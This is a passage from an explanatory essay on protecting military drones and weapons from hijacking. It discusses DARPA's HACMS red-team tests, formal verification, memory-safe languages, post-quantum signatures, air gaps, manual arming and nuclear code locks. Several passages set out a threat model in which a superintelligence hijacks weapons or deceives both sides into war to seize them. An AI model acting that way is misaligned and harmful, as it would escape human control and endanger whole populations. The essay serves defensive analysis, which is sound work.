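The Pentagon's research agency DARPA tested this approach in a programme called HACMS, on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 a hired red team broke into the helicopter and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. Boeing's engineers had been confident that nobody could hack it, DARPA's *HACMS* reports. Hackers also got into the quadcopter through its camera, replaced the encryption keys and flew it back to their own base, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. These are clearer demonstrations of hijacking than anything in GAO's audits of weapons, although neither aircraft fired anything.

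The helicopter has a flight computer, which flies it, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and directs the flight computer. All the mission computer's software originally ran together on Linux, so a break-in anywhere gave access to everything. Boeing's engineers divided the software into compartments on top of seL4. They left the camera software on an ordinary copy of Linux without fixing its flaws, and rewrote the critical parts in a language that prevents memory errors. An order from outside could reach the flight computer only through the compartment that checked whether it was genuine.

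Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the red team had the source code and had attended the design meetings. The team spent six weeks attacking the rebuilt helicopter and failed. To imitate a successful break-in, DARPA then gave the team complete control of the camera's compartment, but the team couldn't get out of it. In February 2017 the team attacked again during a flight with people on board, using the camera software and an infected USB stick. It disrupted some subsystems but never affected how the helicopter flew.

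An attacker with more than six weeks might have found more. But the case for the helicopter's security rested on proofs as well as on surviving an attack, and the red team was mainly useful for exposing assumptions that the engineers had missed. The engineers still assumed that the cryptography was unbreakable, left radio jamming out of scope, and gave only an informal argument that the kernel's guarantees made the whole helicopter secure.

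Besides taking pictures, the camera could lock on to a point on the ground, calculate its coordinates and have the helicopter circle above them, according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). An intruder confined to the camera's compartment could therefore still report a false position. The mission computer checks the camera's data, but plausible false coordinates might pass, much as false GPS signals fooled the test drone in New Mexico.

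DARPA has since used the same tools on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, but adoption has been slow. Eight years after the helicopter's flight, Collins Aerospace (2025) had completed only a first integration of seL4 into its software for drone missions.

### Cheaper proofs and safer languages

One reason for the delay was the amount of expert work verification required, about 20 person-years for seL4. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced that Claude had written proofs for 123 open-source libraries. RBC-Ukraine reports that Claude turned the libraries' existing tests into specifications, then proved that 239 entry points (places where a program passes data into a library) could not crash under stated conditions. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, too many for anyone to read, but a program called Rocq checked them all.

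Claude also found flaws that years of testing had missed. One flaw in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory. In some cases, Claude fixed the code and then proved the repaired version correct.

These proofs are much narrower than seL4's. They rule out crashes from memory errors on inputs up to a set size, in single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors. A decoder could meet that standard and still produce the wrong picture. The label "verified" is also of little use to a buyer who doesn't know which code it covers, because the software underneath the verified code can have bugs. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, the software on which a verified compression program ran. In February 2026 the security company Symbolic Software published five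 vulnerabilities in libraries from Cryspen, which sells verified cryptography. According to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), Cryspen closed the researchers' proposed fixes and accused them of bad faith. Cryspen then published an essay on the strengths and limits of verification.

Rewriting a program in a memory-safe language rules out fewer flaws than a full proof, but it doesn't require a specification. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. With about 64 copies running at a time, Claude translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, for roughly $165,000 at list prices. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, thinks the rewrite would have taken three engineers a year by hand, and that they would never have started it.

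The port mainly targeted use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up, and double-free flaws, in which it gives up the same memory twice. Rust's compiler rejects both. But about 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't guarantee that it will catch them, and Bun still depends on libraries in C and C++. The port also introduced 19 known new bugs, all since fixed. That is few for half a million lines, but an army would want to find such bugs before it used the software in a missile.

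Google has used Rust longer, mainly for new code. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that memory-safety flaws made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025, compared with an industry norm of 70%. Google found one potential memory-safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million, and fixed it before release. Its older C and C++ code had about 1,000 per million.

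One case is weak evidence, but even a pessimistic estimate from it puts the true rate at about 1.1 per million. People have also had less time to search the Rust code for vulnerabilities. Google's figure for C and C++ is about 150 times the density that Ozment and Schechter counted in OpenBSD, so the two figures almost certainly measure different things. The improvement is surely large, but it may not be a thousandfold elsewhere.

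Old weapons contain a lot of C code that nobody wants to rewrite. CHERI, a processor design from Cambridge and SRI International, could protect such code with only small changes to it, but the weapon would need a new processor. Each memory address carries the limits of the region it may be used to reach, and the processor blocks any access outside them. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* (2022), the team proved properties of the design mathematically because any security flaw in it would be in every chip and probably impossible to fix after deployment.

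| Method | Flaws it removes | Flaws it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Full proof, as for seL4 | Any departure of the verified code from its specification | Wrong specifications, hardware faults, unverified start-up code |
| Proofs for the 123 libraries | Crashes from memory errors at the tested entry points | Wrong results, larger inputs, multi-threaded use |
| Rewriting in Rust | Use-after-free and double-free flaws in "safe" code; overflows can no longer corrupt memory | Logic errors, "unsafe" blocks, old libraries |
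| CHERI processor | Access outside a memory region's limits, even in old C code | Logic errors, flaws in the chip |

Rust and CHERI often make a program crash when an attacker would otherwise have hijacked it. If the over-long message reached a drone program written in Rust, the program would stop instead of running the attacker's code. That is a great improvement for a parked drone but a smaller one for a drone in the air, which needs a second program to take over the flying. Losing the drone is still better than letting a superintelligence that wants an army take it over.

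### Rules that nobody wrote down

Many security flaws have nothing to do with memory. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes a program in which one setting required users to prove their identity and another, meant only to delay that check, cancelled it. Nobody noticed the mistake for 21 years, and rewriting the program in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors, would have reproduced it.

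A proof could catch it, but only if someone had specified that no combination of settings may cancel the check. Metz argues in *Cyber Defence* that using AI to verify the world's software has the same limit, because someone must first define how a program should behave, and designers can't foresee everything. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known logic errors, in which software breaks a rule it should follow. Its two best methods found 11 and eight of the errors when the model had to infer the rules from the code, and 20 and 21 when the researchers told it the rules, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). So writing down the rules may now be a bigger obstacle than checking them. Some of the models tested had probably seen the older bugs in training, so the scores are probably a little high.

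The same work found a flaw in Caliptra, a component that checks whether a chip's software is genuine before letting it run. The flaw could have let unverified software run. A proof about a drone's flight program would not protect the drone if its chip had loaded a different program.

Proofs also don't protect against an attacker who deceives the people giving orders. If an attacker tricks someone into signing an order to bomb the wrong depot, a drone proven to obey correctly signed orders will carry it out. Owners can require a second signature from someone who has checked the target independently, but this delays the strike.

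Trained models are even harder to verify. Nobody can define what a truck looks like in terms of pixel values, so there is no complete specification to prove a target-recognition model against. For small models, researchers can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the answer to a particular picture, but that proof doesn't cover the other pictures the model will see on a battlefield. Engineers can instead put a small verified program between the model and the weapon, which might allow an attack only inside a marked area, before a set time and after a signed approval. An attacker could still trick the model into choosing the wrong truck inside that area, or use false navigation signals to make the program allow an attack outside it.

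### Cryptography is an assumption too

The hypothetical drone checks the signature on each order with a public key that matches its owner's secret key. Forging an order without the secret key means solving a mathematical problem that experts believe is far too hard, though nobody has proved this. If an attacker did solve it, even a perfectly verified drone would carry out the forged order, because the signature would pass the check. Software updates depend on signatures in the same way, and one forged update could reach a whole fleet.

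Most current systems rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. The US standards agency NIST has therefore chosen replacements, including ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on such problems by an internal Claude model. One describes a quantum attack that beats earlier ones on some structured lattices. Both standards use structured lattices, but the attack is an improvement only when the keys are far larger than real ones.

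An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the old attack takes 2<sup>0.3*n*</sup> steps for a key of size *n*, and the new one takes 2 to the power (log<sub>2</sub> *n*)<sup>3</sup>. At *n* = 1,024, the old attack needs about 2<sup>307</sup> steps and the new one 2<sup>1000</sup>, so the new one is far slower. At *n* = 16,384, they need about 2<sup>4915</sup> and 2<sup>2744</sup>, and the new one is far faster. Larger keys would then add much less safety than designers had expected. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that a panel of 21 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, drew the same conclusion about the real method. The panel called the computation needed "galactic" but expected improvements soon.

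MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the panel and Britain's NCSC both advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in them. Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* reports that the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to adopt the new standards "immediately". That warning had a different cause, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). It followed unpublished discoveries about the cryptography in use today, though US officials saw no immediate and widespread threat. Under existing US rules, the government's most important systems have until the end of 2031 to adopt the new signatures, and most others have until 2035.

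None of this lets anyone forge an order to a drone that uses ML-DSA. But Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Earlier in 2026, NIST dropped another candidate, HAWK, after Claude found an attack on it. A superintelligence might find mathematics that no human or present AI has thought of, and nobody can sensibly estimate how likely that is.

Owners can spread the risk by having each drone require two signatures based on different mathematics, so that a forger has to break both. NIST has also standardised SLH-DSA, whose signatures are large but don't depend on lattices. Alternatively, technicians could avoid public-key mathematics by loading a shared secret key into each drone by hand. Each drone would need a different key, or an enemy who captured one could command the rest, and somebody would have to deliver and guard thousands of keys. Engineers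 should be able to replace whichever method the owners choose. A weapon that will serve until the 2050s can't switch to a new NIST standard if its only public key is burned into a chip.

### Cutting the connection

Some defences still work when the software is insecure. An air gap makes an attack slower and riskier, since somebody has to carry the program in, and it keeps the attacker from sending new instructions once the owner reacts. But data still has to cross the gap somehow, and an attacker's program can cross with it. Later versions of Stuxnet started on the computers of outside companies with links to Iran's nuclear programme and travelled on USB sticks. They used a Windows flaw that ran the program as soon as someone opened the stick's folder. Even the Little Bird had a USB port, for storing flight data, although US military systems usually restrict such ports.

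Isolation makes weapons much less effective. An air-defence battery cut off from other units can't use their radar, so it detects fewer targets and fires later. The Army's NGC2 exists to close that sort of gap. Isolated machines also have to be patched by hand, which may leave them with more old flaws than connected ones.

A one-way link is a compromise. The simplest is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other, so no software error can send data backwards. A power plant can use one to report its temperatures to head office without accepting any data. But head office can't adjust the plant through the link, and updates need another way in. Armies tend to use such links in the opposite direction, to bring outside information into secret networks without leaking secrets, but this also lets in whatever a hijacker has hidden in the data.

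Buying from varied suppliers is meant to prevent all the machines from being hijacked at once, even if some are. It costs more because the cost per unit falls as a factory produces more. If the cost per drone falls by 15% each time output doubles, splitting an order for 8,000 drones evenly among eight suppliers loses three doublings, so the last drones cost about 63% more than if one supplier had built them all (1 / 0.85<sup>3</sup>). Crews also need more kinds of training and spare parts. The variety may be superficial, since eight suppliers can build on the same radio software or have the same AI write their code. A small supplier may also be worse at security than a big one.

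### Pins, keys and codes

A mechanical switch that breaks the firing circuit until someone on site closes it does not rely on software. Crews of first-person-view drones usually attach the battery and warhead by hand already, so closing the switch would add little work. This protection would disappear if armies moved to automatic stations that store, charge and launch armed drones without people.

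Physical arming limits how fast an attacker could use a hijacked stockpile. If 100 crews each need three minutes per weapon, arming 10,000 weapons takes

10,000 × 3 / 100 = 300 minutes,

or five hours, during which any crew might become suspicious. The delay is also the main military objection. A warship can't send a sailor to close a switch while a missile is ten seconds away, and crews near the front would be exposed to fire. Nor does arming by hand protect weapons that are already armed. A superintelligence could wait for a war, or start one by deceiving both sides, and take over the weapons after people had armed them.

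Nuclear weapons have the strictest locks. In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting them with permissive action links, which prevent a weapon from being armed without a code held elsewhere. It did so largely out of fear that allied troops or rogue officers might use American bombs stationed in Europe. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Ten guesses at a six-digit code have a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding, however intelligent the guesser is. Many warheads also contain sensors that prevent arming until they detect the forces of a real flight.

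Commanders worry about the opposite failure, in which the president orders the use of a weapon and it doesn't work because the code never arrived. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the Air Force had for years set the codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied it. Even if Blair was wrong, commanders have a motive to weaken the codes, and it would be stronger with weapons that soldiers use every day. Headquarters can hold the codes for a few thousand bombs that nobody expects to use, but an army that launches thousands of drones a day would have to distribute codes by computer. An intruder could then steal the codes or make the system issue them.

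### Banning or limiting remote control

The AI Horizon essay *If you are worried about dangerous AI you should be in favour* proposes an international treaty against both remote-controlled and autonomous weapons. If that proves unrealistic, it recommends that armies keep only a small, fixed number of remote-controlled weapons, arm them only by hand, and buy them under stricter oversight. It argues that remote use should be harder for more destructive weapons and impossible for nuclear weapons. According to the essay, armies will probably reply that their systems cannot be hacked and that their enemies would not give up their own weapons.

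HACMS makes the first reply slightly more plausible, but only for systems built with its methods. The second reply is much stronger. Drones carry out most of the strikes in Ukraine, so an army that gave them up while its enemy kept them would probably lose. Inspectors would also struggle to verify a ban, because strapping a grenade to an ordinary commercial drone turns it into a remote-controlled weapon. Even under a ban, a superintelligence could hijack the weapons of any country that cheated, and there might be fewer legal weapons left to oppose it.

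The essay argues for acting early, while arsenals are very limited and armies have less to give up. It is too late to do that for small drones, which Russia and Ukraine have deployed by the million, but it may not be too late for remotely operated bombers, long-range missile launchers and large warships. These are fewer, easier to count and far more useful to someone trying to seize a country. Armies would give up less under a limit on those weapons than under a general ban, though they would still have to put crews back into danger or accept shorter missions.

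Governments are now drafting a treaty on autonomous weapons. If it banned them but still allowed remotely controlled weapons, an army could comply by adding a radio link and a human pilot. That might satisfy critics who want a human to make each decision to kill, but the radio link would also give hijackers a way to try to take control of the weapon in flight.
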